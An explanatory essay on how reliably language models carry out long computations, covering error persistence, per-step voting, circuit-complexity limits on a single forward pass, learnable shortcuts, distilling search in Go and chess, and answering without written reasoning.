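Even when a mistake doesn't cause new ones, it can remain until the end of a run. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), the small model Qwen3-8B processed 400 records in a row without reasoning. For each record, it had to add one to a counter, add two integers and report whether the record's code had appeared before. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. But its error rate for recognizing repeated codes rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second, partly because some repeats were then much further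 apart.

Serval then raised one counter value in the model's history by ten. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the wrong number, which shows that an error can persist through many correct steps. When every later message included a reminder of the correct count, the model returned to it within two steps.

Such persistent errors are common in practical work too. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) classifies the mistakes models make in long data analyses. In the largest category, the model's work on a turn was correct but relied on a wrong result from an earlier turn.

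In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude read and label 95 failed runs of systems in which several models work together. The mistake that led to failure typically came early, a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the final failure, and in most of those no model acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often such systems recover.

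Newer models still do worse on longer tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for simulated 3D scenes in which one event has to cause the next. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 working through Claude Code scored about a fifth as high on 13-stage tasks as on short ones. GPT-6 Astra working through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had the smallest drop. The length of task a model can handle can therefore vary considerably with the software it works through.

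### Following the steps or running code

The way errors multiply also helps explain when a model should write a program instead of working through the steps itself. A model that works through the steps can make a new error at each one. A program with a mistake in it can also give a wrong answer, but a correct program stays correct however long it runs.

*DuET* tested GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, and found that at about 100 steps, running the model's own code became more reliable than having the model work through an outline. When the code was correct, running it always gave the right output, while working through the outline did so in 87% of cases. When the code was wrong, running it gave the right output in 39% of cases, and working through the outline did so in 54%.

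A rough calculation gives the two methods' break-even point. If running code gives the right output with probability *q*, the model's own execution is better until *p*ⁿ falls below *q*, at *n* = ln *q* / ln *p* steps. The code-running method was right in 74% of cases overall, so a break-even point of 100 steps corresponds to a per-step accuracy *p* of about 99.7%. The actual point depends on the model and the task, and the test had only 76 problems. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes per step but also write better code.

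### Correcting errors by voting

If mistakes are independent, repeating every step and taking the majority answer greatly reduces errors. Suppose a model attempts each step three times, with a 1% chance of error each time. The majority is wrong only if at least two attempts are wrong, so the chance of error per step falls to at most 3*e*² − 2*e*³, where *e* is the error rate of a single attempt, or about 0.03%. This raises the 50% horizon from 69 steps to about 2,300. Five attempts per step would raise it to about 70,000.

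The vote has to happen after each step, so that the next step starts from a corrected state. Voting only on final answers would be much less useful. With a 1% error rate per step, only about one run in 23,000 completes 1,000 steps without a mistake, so the correct answer might not be among the candidates.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with 20 disks takes at least 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading reasoning models usually failed beyond five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) when they wrote out the whole solution.

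The system splits the task into single moves and calls GPT-4.1 mini separately for each attempt at a move. Each call contains the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. The system repeats the call until one answer has three more votes than any other, then passes the winning position to the next call. The system made every move correctly.

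The mathematics shows why a lead of only three votes is enough. If the model is right with probability *p* and all its wrong answers are the same, the right answer reaches a lead of *k* votes first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)ᵏ).

Suppose a system votes on each step of a task with about a million steps, and accepts an answer once it leads by three votes. If each vote has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion steps, and the chance of completing the whole task without an error is about 99.9%. Without voting, the system would make about a thousand errors on average. If the error rate were 1%, a lead of three would give only a 34% chance of success, but a lead of four would give 99%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only a few more votes per step.

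This result depends on splitting the task into single moves. If each call had to produce many moves, two attempts would rarely agree on all of them, and the expected cost would grow exponentially with the number of moves per call.

The system also had much of what it needed in advance. The strategy determines each move, the position of the disks contains all the relevant history, and the system can compare two answers exactly. Meyerson and colleagues could also measure the error rate beforehand because they knew the right answer to every step. Few real research questions have any of these properties. The result shows that an unreliable model can execute a known procedure for a very long time, but not that it can find the procedure or divide an open-ended task into such steps. The run also took more than three million calls to the model, whereas a predictor is supposed to use less computation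 than the process it replaces.

### Why shared errors defeat voting

Voting fails when separate attempts make the same mistake. Suppose that, at one step in a run of 1,000, the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time. This hardly affects its average per-step accuracy. But a majority of three attempts gets that step right only 35% of the time, compared with 40% for a single attempt. With 101 attempts, the figure is about 2%. More votes make the system more likely to choose the model's most common answer, whether or not it is right.

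Even on the Tower of Hanoi, attempts shared some errors. The first two attempts were both wrong at a few steps, which is more than would be expected by chance. One step took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced the problem by discarding answers that were very long or in the wrong format, since these often came from confused reasoning. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

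Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, used a task with harder steps, Checkers Jumping, in which two groups of coloured pieces on a line have to change places by sliding and jumping. They again gave the model the strategy and asked for one move at a time. The error rate was near zero for most moves, but above 50% for a few moves in the larger puzzles. The table shows how often the model o4-mini solved the whole puzzle.

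| Number of moves | One attempt per move | Voting on each move | Looking ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |

Voting worked well on the smaller puzzle and poorly on the one with only 25 more moves. In the third method, the model predicts eight moves in a row whenever its attempts disagree, and the system combines predictions that started from neighbouring positions. A wrong move may lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which the model can then detect and correct. This method helps only if the attempts disagree. Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models made errors on different moves, so a vote among several models might correct some errors that one model makes consistently.

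Votes on whole traces also reach a limit. When Sun and colleagues took the most common of 31 traces, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy rose from 42% to 55%, yet at least one of the 31 was fully correct in 86% of cases. So in many cases the model produced the right trace but produced some wrong trace at least as often. In tests with two other models, adding voters beyond about 32 to 64 helped little.

In the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues compared voting with written reasoning that used the same number of tokens. Voting helped only slightly, and reasoning helped much more. All the attempts in a vote read the same history, so an earlier mistake can cause errors in all of them.

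Errors in direct prediction are even harder to correct this way, because there are no intermediate states to vote on. If the computation is too long for a single forward pass and the model has not learned a shorter way to the answer, further attempts are likely to fail for the same reason.

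## Which long computations have shortcuts that a network can learn?

A long computation has a shortcut if its steps follow a simple pattern or can be combined in groups. Many processes that keep track of only a few things have one, and networks often learn it in training. The learned shortcut may work only at the lengths the network was trained on, though. Other computations, such as cryptographic hashes, appear to have no shortcut. No fast predictor can be right about every program. Researchers disagree about how much of human reasoning has to happen one step at a time.

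### Why no fast predictor is always right

Suppose that a program P can predict whether any other program will print 0 or 1. P is right about every program that finishes within a million steps, and it always answers within 100,000. The following argument shows that P can't exist:

1. Write a program D that contains a copy of P. D takes the text of some program as its input.
2. D uses P to predict what that program would print if it received its own text as input.
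3. D prints the opposite, so it prints 1 if P answers 0, and 0 if P answers 1.
4. Run D on its own text. P predicts what D will print, and D prints the opposite.

D spends at most 100,000 steps on P's prediction and a few more on reversing it, so it finishes well within a million steps and P should have been right about it. The contradiction disappears if P is slow. A predictor that runs the other program needs as many steps as that program, so D would go over the limit, and P's guarantee doesn't cover programs that do.

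Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns used an argument of this kind in 1965 to prove the time hierarchy theorem, which states that computers can solve more problems if they have sufficiently more time. For example, there are problems that a program can solve in about *n*³ steps but that no program can solve in *n*² steps, where *n* is the length of the input. The theorem doesn't depend on any unproved assumption.

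This argument does little to rule out good predictors, because D has to be large enough to contain P and slow enough to run it. To defeat CWM, D would have to include its 32 billion weights and perform tens of billions of operations. The program that prints 251502 performs only a few thousand, far fewer than one forward pass, so the argument doesn't show that a network can't predict its output.

The theorem also guarantees only that some predictions will be wrong. A predictor could fail on D and still be right about 99.9% of the programs that people write. Similarly, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow argues in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that neural networks may work well on the cases people care about even if P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are not easy to solve.

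### What one forward pass can compute

Complexity theorists use circuits to study the limited sequential work a forward pass can do. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes in zeros and ones and outputs a 0 or a 1. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. With unlimited parallel hardware, depth determines how long the circuit takes to run.

TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth can solve. As the input gets longer, these circuits can get wider but not deeper, and the number of gates can grow at most polynomially. Each gate can have any number of inputs. As *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) explains, the gates include majority gates, which output 1 if most of their inputs are 1 and let a circuit count within a single layer. TC⁰ contains some quite demanding problems, such as multiplying long numbers and sorting lists.

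Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰ in one forward pass. They assumed that the network's numerical precision grows only logarithmically with the length of the text. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than anyone would use in practice. The limit comes from the parallel design that makes transformers practical to train at a large scale, and Merrill and Sabharwal expect any equally parallel network to have similar limits.

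Tracking five differently coloured cups in a row is a simple example of a problem that is probably outside TC⁰. Each move reorders the cups, for instance by swapping the first and third, and the problem is to find where every cup ends up. Two consecutive moves are equivalent to a single reordering, so a computer can combine moves in pairs, as it can combine digits to find parity, and reduce 1,024 moves to one in ten rounds.

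The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of moves, which puts the problem in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits can solve when their depth grows with the logarithm of the input length and each gate has a small, fixed number of inputs. David Barrington proved in 1989 that tracking five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If constant depth were enough to track five objects, it would therefore be enough for every problem in NC¹, and most complexity theorists believe it is not. If they are right, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot track five objects through arbitrarily many moves in one pass.

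*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) points out that the limit for unlimited lengths doesn't explain mistakes on inputs of ordinary length. Even a million moves require only 20 rounds of pairing, and large transformers have dozens of layers. In a small experiment in *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026), transformers with two and six layers, and one that reused its layers, tracked the five objects correctly in at most 14.4% of strings of 40 moves, although their training included strings of that length. That limit can't explain failures at 40 moves, so the networks were either too small or didn't learn the method.

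Some other designs avoid the limit in theory. According to *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), a network called GDN, which updates a memory as it reads, can track any process with a finite number of states. But some other networks that update a memory, such as Mamba, have the same TC⁰ limit as transformers.

Written reasoning also removes the limit. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer that writes *T* steps can solve any problem that a circuit with *T* gates can, however deep the circuit is. In their experiments, writing out steps greatly improved accuracy at combining permutations, squaring a number repeatedly and computing a circuit's output, especially for transformers with few layers.

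Writing out intermediate steps helps a transformer much only if there are enough of them. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal found that transformers gain little if the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the input length, and more if it grows in proportion to the input length. Lengthening an input from 1,000 tokens to a million would add only about ten steps with logarithmic growth, but would multiply the number of steps by a thousand with proportional growth.

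### How firm these limits are in late 2026

No proof that TC⁰ differs from NC¹ appears to be public as of early December 2026, although AI systems proved or disproved many old conjectures in complexity theory that autumn. OpenAI published solutions to 372 open problems in October, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), but the theory results listed in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) do not include such a proof. Two November papers, *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* and *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, still assume that the two classes differ.

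In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP. They show that circuits that add and multiply numbers need more than polynomially many operations to compute a quantity called the permanent. In *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow explains that these circuits can be much weaker than ordinary ones, and that the proofs provide no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes. Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not by itself show that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different.

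Researchers seem to be a long way from proving that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) considers circuits made of threshold gates, which add up weighted inputs and output 1 if the sum is large enough, much like the units in a neural network. Researchers are still trying to find a specific function that two-layer circuits of these gates can't compute with polynomially many gates. Separating TC⁰ from NC¹ requires such a result for every fixed number of layers.

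Widely held beliefs about which problems are hard can also be wrong. In 3-SAT, the task is to find values that satisfy a list of logical conditions with three variables each. For decades, many researchers accepted the exponential time hypothesis, which states that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. Researchers used it to show that many other problems were hard. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how OpenAI disproved the hypothesis in October with an algorithm that is faster than exponential, though still slower than polynomial.

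Common calculations can have undiscovered shortcuts too. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) lists new methods for multiplying long integers and for the Fourier transform, a standard tool in signal processing, that beat a speed barrier dating from the 1960s. The improvement is extremely small, but few people expected any. So the lack of a known shortcut is only moderate evidence that none exists. But a network trained on examples of inputs and outputs is unlikely to find a shortcut that experts missed for 60 years, and a predictor can only use what it learns in training.

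### Shortcuts for step-by-step processes

In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), Liu and colleagues studied finite automata. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of possible states. It reads one symbol at a time, and its current state and that symbol determine its next state. A turnstile is an example, because a coin unlocks it and a push locks it again. The obvious way to find the final state after *T* symbols is to process them one by one, which takes *T* steps. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can often find it with far fewer than *T* layers.

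Suppose the task is to count the ones in 11110111 and give the remainder after dividing by 3. An automaton with three states can do this by reading the eight digits in order. A tree of partial results needs only three rounds:

| Round | Remainders |
|---|---|
| Single digits | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| Groups of two | 2, 2, 1, 2 |
| Groups of four | 1, 0 |
| All eight digits | 1 |

In the third row, for example, 2 + 2 = 4, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. The final answer is right, since there are seven ones and 7 = 2 × 3 + 1.

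A transformer can use an even shallower method. One attention layer can average all the digits, which gives 7/8 here. Multiplying by the length gives 7, and later layers only have to find the remainder. This method takes the same number of layers for any input length, but it needs more precise numbers as the count grows. According to *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, transformers can't do this kind of counting at every length if precision is more limited than Merrill and Sabharwal assumed.

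The tree method works for every finite automaton. Each group of symbols gets a small table instead of a remainder, and the table lists the final state for every possible starting state. For a lamp with the commands "on", "off" and "toggle", the table lists whether the lamp ends up on or off from each of its two starting states.

| Commands | Final state if the lamp starts off | Final state if it starts on |
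|---|---|---|
| toggle, toggle | off | on |
| off, toggle | on | on |
| toggle, toggle, off, toggle | on | on |

The last row follows from the two above it. A computer can work out the table for the second half of the commands without the result of the first half, so it can run both halves in parallel.

Such tables are practical only if there are few states. A program with ten 32-bit variables has 2³²⁰ possible states, more than 10⁹⁶, so no table could list them all. A shortcut for this program has to use some special structure in its steps.

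The program that prints 251502 has this structure. Each step replaces the two counts and the total with sums of their old values and fixed numbers. Two consecutive steps combine into a single update of the same form, so a few coefficients can describe any run of steps. A computer can therefore repeatedly combine the 1,002 steps in pairs and finish in ten rounds. This method works for any string of zeros and ones, while the formula *m*(*m* + 1) works only for repeated "01".

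### What training can find

These results show that a transformer with the right weights could use a shortcut, but training still has to find those weights. Liu and colleagues found in experiments that it often does, though the shortcuts can be fragile. The networks in *The Lagrangian Brain* also learned simpler tasks than tracking five objects, such as parity and tracking three objects. On strings longer than those in their training data, the transformers got at most three in a thousand right. An LSTM, which updates its memory one step at a time, made no mistakes on these tasks. Parity and tracking three objects are both in TC⁰, so depth alone doesn't explain the transformers' failure.

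Some shortcuts are almost impossible to learn from final answers. Wies and colleagues analysed an example in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022). Each input is a string of random zeros and ones, say 32 of them, and only 16 of the positions matter. The answer is the parity of the digits in those positions, 1 if their sum is odd and 0 if it is even. The network has to learn from examples which positions matter.

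About 601 million sets of 16 positions are possible. Training normally works by making small changes that slightly improve the answers. But here, a network that uses 15 of the right positions and omits the last is correct only when the omitted digit is 0, which is half the time, and a network that uses a completely wrong set does just as well. The training signal therefore contains almost no information about which positions to use.

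Intermediate labels solve this problem. Suppose each example also gives the parity of each successive pair of relevant digits, then of each group of four and each group of eight. To learn the first label, the network only has to find the right pair of digits among 496. The parity of that pair always matches the label, while the parity of any other pair matches it half the time. Each later label combines two earlier ones, so it is just as easy to learn.

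Wies and colleagues proved that with these labels, the number of training updates a network needs grows only polynomially with the length of the input. Without them, it grows exponentially, even if the network only has to do slightly better than guessing. Gradually adjusting the weights fails in this case even though the examples contain enough information. An algorithm that treats each example as an equation could identify the 16 positions from a few dozen of them.

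Predicting a program's output is easier in one respect, because the program's text specifies which digits to use. IDA may also provide some of the benefit of intermediate labels. The distilled model trains only on final answers, but these include answers to the subquestions. If the questions specify the digits' positions, the model can learn parities of two digits, then four, then eight, so it has already learned most of the method when it reaches 16.

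The output of a cryptographic hash function is an extreme case of an answer that gives no partial credit. SHA-256, a common one, converts a file of any size into 256 bits. It divides the file into blocks and mixes each block into the result in 64 rounds. Changing one bit of the file changes about half of the output bits, in a pattern that looks random. People use hashes to detect altered files, which would be unsafe if someone could easily find another file with the same hash.

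Researchers have attacked SHA-256 for more than 20 years without publishing a way to predict its output with much less computation than running it takes, though nobody has proved that no such method exists. A network trained on files and their hashes would probably never do better than chance, since learning part of the calculation would not make its answers more accurate. A model that has learned the algorithm can write out all the steps, but it is then running the algorithm rather than predicting the result.

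Hashing a short file, at 64 rounds per block, takes fewer rounds than the number of iterations in many loops that models predict correctly. The hash is hard to predict because nobody knows how to combine its rounds into a shorter computation.

### Which deliberations have shortcuts

The table compares several processes by how many rounds a computer needs if it can do any number of operations in parallel. *T* is the number of steps in the original process.

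| Process | Best known shortcut | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| The program that prints 251502, when its input repeats "01" | A formula | One multiplication |
| Counting ones and taking the remainder after division by 3 | Counting all the digits at once | A fixed number |
| The same program with any input | Combining steps in pairs | About log₂ *T* |
| Tracking five objects | Combining moves in pairs | About log₂ *T* |
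| Hashing a file, then hashing the result, *T* times in all | None | *T* |

Direct prediction is most likely to work on the first two processes. A network with enough layers could predict the outcomes of quite long runs of the next two, if it learns the method during training. A forward pass will almost certainly fail on the last process once *T* is large.

For some processes, the shortcut depends on knowing a particular fact. One example is squaring 2 ten times in succession, keeping only the remainder after division by 77 each time. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can skip most of the squarings. The tenth result is the remainder when 2 to the power 2¹⁰ = 1,024 is divided by 77, and Euler's theorem lets them replace the exponent 1,024 with its remainder after division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. That remainder is 4, and 2⁴ = 16.

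Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed in 1996 to use this calculation as a "time-lock puzzle", which hides a message for a chosen length of time. The puzzle's creator multiplies two very large prime numbers and publishes only the product. The creator can use the shortcut, but anyone who can't factor the product has to do billions of squarings in order. A model predicting a long deliberation could be in either position, depending on what it has learned.

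### Is human reasoning inherently serial?

A problem is inherently serial if no amount of parallel hardware can make it much faster. The usual theoretical examples are P-complete problems, the hardest problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. One is computing the output of a given circuit, where each gate can be evaluated only after the gates that feed into it. If a parallel computer could solve this problem quickly, it could do the same for every other problem with a polynomial-time algorithm, which most theorists think is impossible.

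*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that many practical tasks are serial, and that current machine learning models have too little capacity for serial work. Its examples include simulating physical systems, making a series of decisions, and answering questions that require several steps of reasoning. It also cites Amdahl's law, which limits how much parallel work can speed up a task. If a fact-checker's 40-hour investigation contains 10 hours of steps that each depend on the one before, adding assistants can make it at most four times faster, because those steps will still take 10 hours.

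A rough comparison with the brain supports the hypothesis. A neuron takes at least a few thousandths of a second to respond to another, so a one-second judgment can involve at most several hundred steps in sequence. A 40-hour week allows tens of millions. One forward pass of the largest Gemma 3 model performs fewer than 12,000 operations in sequence. These operations are very different from the brain's steps, and nobody knows how many of the brain's steps depend on each other. Still, one pass seems to have enough depth for a quick human judgment and perhaps far too little for a week of closely connected reasoning.

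There are good reasons to doubt that the steps of most deliberations depend on each other so closely. The fact-checker spends much of the week reading, and ten people can read ten documents at the same time. Results about P-complete problems also concern the hardest cases, which may be rare. For example, the sequential assignments task in the 2018 IDA experiment is a small version of the circuit problem, but if each definition in a list refers to two random earlier ones, the longest chain of dependencies is usually much shorter than the list. All five tasks in that experiment have efficient algorithms, so its success is little evidence about serial reasoning.

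Seriality also matters less when the network only has to predict a summary of the result. To predict the position of every molecule in a gas, a computer has to simulate an enormous number of collisions in order, but it can predict the pressure with one short formula. A verdict of "true" or "false" is also a summary. The disagreement is therefore partly about which human questions are like the pressure of a gas, in that their answers can be predicted without working through every step.

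The same investigation can contain both steps that a model can shortcut and steps that it may have to follow. A predictor may learn that a certain politician's crime figures are usually wrong, and match most of the fact-checker's verdicts in a single pass. But suppose the fact-checker finds a document that leads them to phone a retired official, whose answer reverses the verdict. To predict that outcome reliably, the model needs some sign of it in the claim itself, or it has to follow the same chain of discoveries.

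## How much of a slow search or line of reasoning can a fast model absorb?

A fast model can absorb much of a slow search or line of reasoning, but the slow process usually gives better answers. A Go network trained on its own searches plays far better when it searches, but even without searching it plays nearly as well as an early program that beat the European champion. In a 2025 test on easy competition math problems, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% when it had to answer immediately and 91% when it could reason first. Training models to skip their written steps has worked on some tasks, such as multiplication, but failed on others.

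### Go: a network trained on its own searches

AlphaGo Zero is a Go program that began with random play and learned by playing against itself, in a training loop much like IDA's. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe its single network, which takes a board position and gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program uses this network in a tree search that repeats three steps:

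1. Selection: starting from the current position, the search follows promising moves through the positions it has already examined. It prefers moves that have led to good evaluations, and moves that the network considers likely but the search has rarely tried.
2. Evaluation: when the search reaches a new position, it runs the network once to get move probabilities and an estimate of the winner.
3. Update: the search adds this estimate to the average for every move that led to the position.

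During training, the program did this 1,600 times per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. Each move's share of visits became its search probability. These probabilities usually favoured much stronger moves than the network's own probabilities did.

The network then learned to predict the search probabilities and the winner of the game. For each position, training reduces the quantity

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*,

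plus a small penalty for large weights. Here *z* is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost, and *v* is the network's estimate of *z*. For each move, *π* is the search probability and *p* is the network's probability.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the search visits them 300, 1,200 and 100 times. These visits give search probabilities of about 19%, 75% and 6%, so training shifts the network towards the second move. The network will then favour that move without a search, and a new search can start from this better guess. DeepMind (2017) therefore describes the program as its own teacher.

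The estimate of the winner is a prediction about an even longer process, since both players run a new search before every remaining move.

Silver and colleagues trained the final version for 40 days on 29 million games. They then compared it with earlier programs, allowing five seconds of thinking time per move. They also included a player that always chose the network's most probable move without searching.

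| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

On this scale, a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. The network alone would therefore win more than a third of its games against AlphaGo Fan, which used search. But it is 2,130 points behind the full program and would win fewer than one in 100,000 games against it, if the rating formula holds over such a large gap.

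Without search, the trained network played Go far better than its early searches had, because those searches relied on an untrained network. It couldn't match its latest searches, because every improvement in the network also improved the search.

The ratings don't measure how often the network and the search choose the same move. Even if they agree on 95% of moves, one bad move among the other 5% can lose a game. A small drop in agreement can therefore cause a large drop in playing strength.

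Ladders in Go may be an example of a search that is hard for a network to absorb. A ladder is a sequence of forced moves that can run across the whole board, and a single distant stone can change its result. Ladders are one of the first things human players learn, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in training. This is probably because working out a ladder requires following many moves in order, though Silver and colleagues did not test that explanation.

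### Chess without search

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the method to other games with the program AlphaZero. Both programs still search when they play. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues tested how well a network can play chess without any search.

"Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" describes a transformer with 270 million weights that learned to predict how Stockfish 16, a leading chess program, estimates the chance of winning after a move. The training positions came from 10 million human games on the website Lichess. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move, which produced about 15 billion training examples. To play, the transformer scores every legal move and picks the best, without considering the opponent's replies.

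The model reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. The researchers suggest that the gap arises because people often resign in losing positions, and because the model's occasional tactical mistakes do more damage against programs.

The model did badly in some kinds of position:

- Repeated positions: it sees only the current board, so it can't tell when a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw.
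- Easily won positions: when nearly every move wins, all the estimates are close to 100%. The model then has little reason to prefer a move that makes progress and can wander without finishing the game. The researchers used Stockfish to help choose the move in such cases.
- Sharp tactical positions: its accuracy on chess puzzles fell as the puzzles got harder.

Missing information causes the first problem, and more training wouldn't solve it. The second arises because the model predicts only the result of each move, not the plan behind it.

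A better network design can reach the same skill with less computation. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a transformer that better represents the squares of the board and matches the earlier model's strength with about a thirtieth of the computation.

In both Go and chess, a network can learn enough from searches to choose good moves in most positions. Search still improves play a great deal, especially where the right move depends on an exact sequence of replies.

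### Language models that answer at once

A language model's written reasoning is also a slow process, and researchers can measure how much of its benefit remains when the model has to answer immediately. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, did this with 907 fairly easy competition problems. About 600 came from MATHCOUNTS, an American maths contest for middle-school pupils, and most of the rest came from Hungarian high-school contests. The prompt contained ten examples with answers and an instruction to give only a number.

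Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% of the problems right without written reasoning and 90.6% with it. Stating the problem five times in the prompt instead of once raised the score without reasoning to 51%. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler, which carries no information about the problem, had the same effect.

These accuracy figures also limit how often the model's quick answers could match its slow ones. If it gets 45% of the problems right immediately and 90.6% after reasoning, the two sets of answers must agree on between 36% and 55% of the problems. Distillation would have to close most of the gap between the quick and slow answers before the quick ones could replace the slow ones.

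Greenblatt also generated arithmetic problems with five to seven operations, such as (77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68)), where "//" means division rounded down. The answer is 2034, and the longest chain of operations that depend on each other has five steps. The table shows how often several models answered such problems correctly without written reasoning.

| Model | Problem stated once | Stated ten times | Filler from 1 to 100 |
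|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 68% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% | 60% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43% | 60% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 33% | 26% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 17% | 17% | 18% |
| GPT-4 | 11% | 11% | 10% |

Gemini 3 Pro's low score with filler may be misleading because Greenblatt could not switch off the model's reasoning and counted any response that included reasoning as wrong.

The competition problems involve a lot of arithmetic, so the results don't show whether repeats and filler help with other kinds of thinking. More than 2% of the answers used for marking may be wrong, because Claude extracted the problems from PDF files without careful checks. Some of the problems are probably also in the models' training data. Greenblatt rejected several better-known collections for this reason, after Opus 4.5 immediately answered 80 to 90% of their problems and did as well on hard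 ones as on easy ones. On the chosen problems, accuracy fell steadily with difficulty, which suggests that memorization was not a large factor.

Greenblatt's *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (2025) expresses the same ability as a length of time. Without writing out its reasoning, Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of solving a problem that would take a strong high-school contestant about 3.5 minutes. Opus 4.5 itself estimated how long each problem would take, and no people were timed.

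### More steps and newer models

Direct prediction also gets worse as problems need more steps. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), Greenblatt gave models questions that combine several facts, each needed to look up the next. For one question, models had to name the state flower of the US state whose number in the order of joining the union equals Alexander Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state is Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod. Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly.

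| Facts in the chain | Gemini 3 Pro without filler | With filler from 1 to 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46% | 60% |
| 3 | 18% | 34% |

Every model performed at or near chance on four-fact questions. Newer models do much better than GPT-4, which got only 10% of the two-fact questions right, but they still handle only a few steps at a time.

Recalling the facts seems to be a large part of the difficulty. When the prompt included tables of all the relevant facts and repeated them along with the question, Opus 4.5 correctly answered all of the two- and three-step questions and more than 75% of the four-step ones. Models were better at adding up several unrelated facts than at following a chain of the same length.

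How a model learned a fact can also matter. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught models invented facts through extra training. The models could sometimes combine an invented fact with one they already knew, but without written reasoning they failed to combine two invented facts. Answers newly learned through distillation may therefore not be available for further silent reasoning in the way that familiar facts are.

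*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested some newer models on multiplication, again without written reasoning. Most models got more than 90% of products of two three-digit numbers right. With four-digit numbers, scores ranged from 32% to 99%, and the leading models could not multiply five-digit numbers.

Without filler, GPT-5.5 got 98.5% of the four-digit products and 99.8% of arithmetic problems like Greenblatt's right. GPT-5.2 had scored only 23% on the same arithmetic problems. Part of this improvement may come from discarded responses. The researchers could prevent some models from reasoning, but not GPT-5.5, so they discarded responses in which it reasoned despite the instructions. A model is more likely to do this on hard problems, so the remaining ones may be easier than average.

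The same problem affects Claude Opus 4.6, whose arithmetic score rose from 62% to 92% with filler. When asked to produce the filler, it included reasoning in about 90% of its responses, so the higher score is poor evidence of what it can do without writing out its reasoning.

### Why text without information can help

A transformer processes every token through all its blocks, even meaningless filler tokens. At each filler token, it can compute something from the question and store the result as internal values. When it reaches the answer, it can use all these results.

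Filler thus gives the model more room for parallel work, but it doesn't extend the longest possible chain of steps, because the filler is fixed in advance and no result feeds back into the input. Written reasoning gives the model more room for parallel work and also allows a longer chain.

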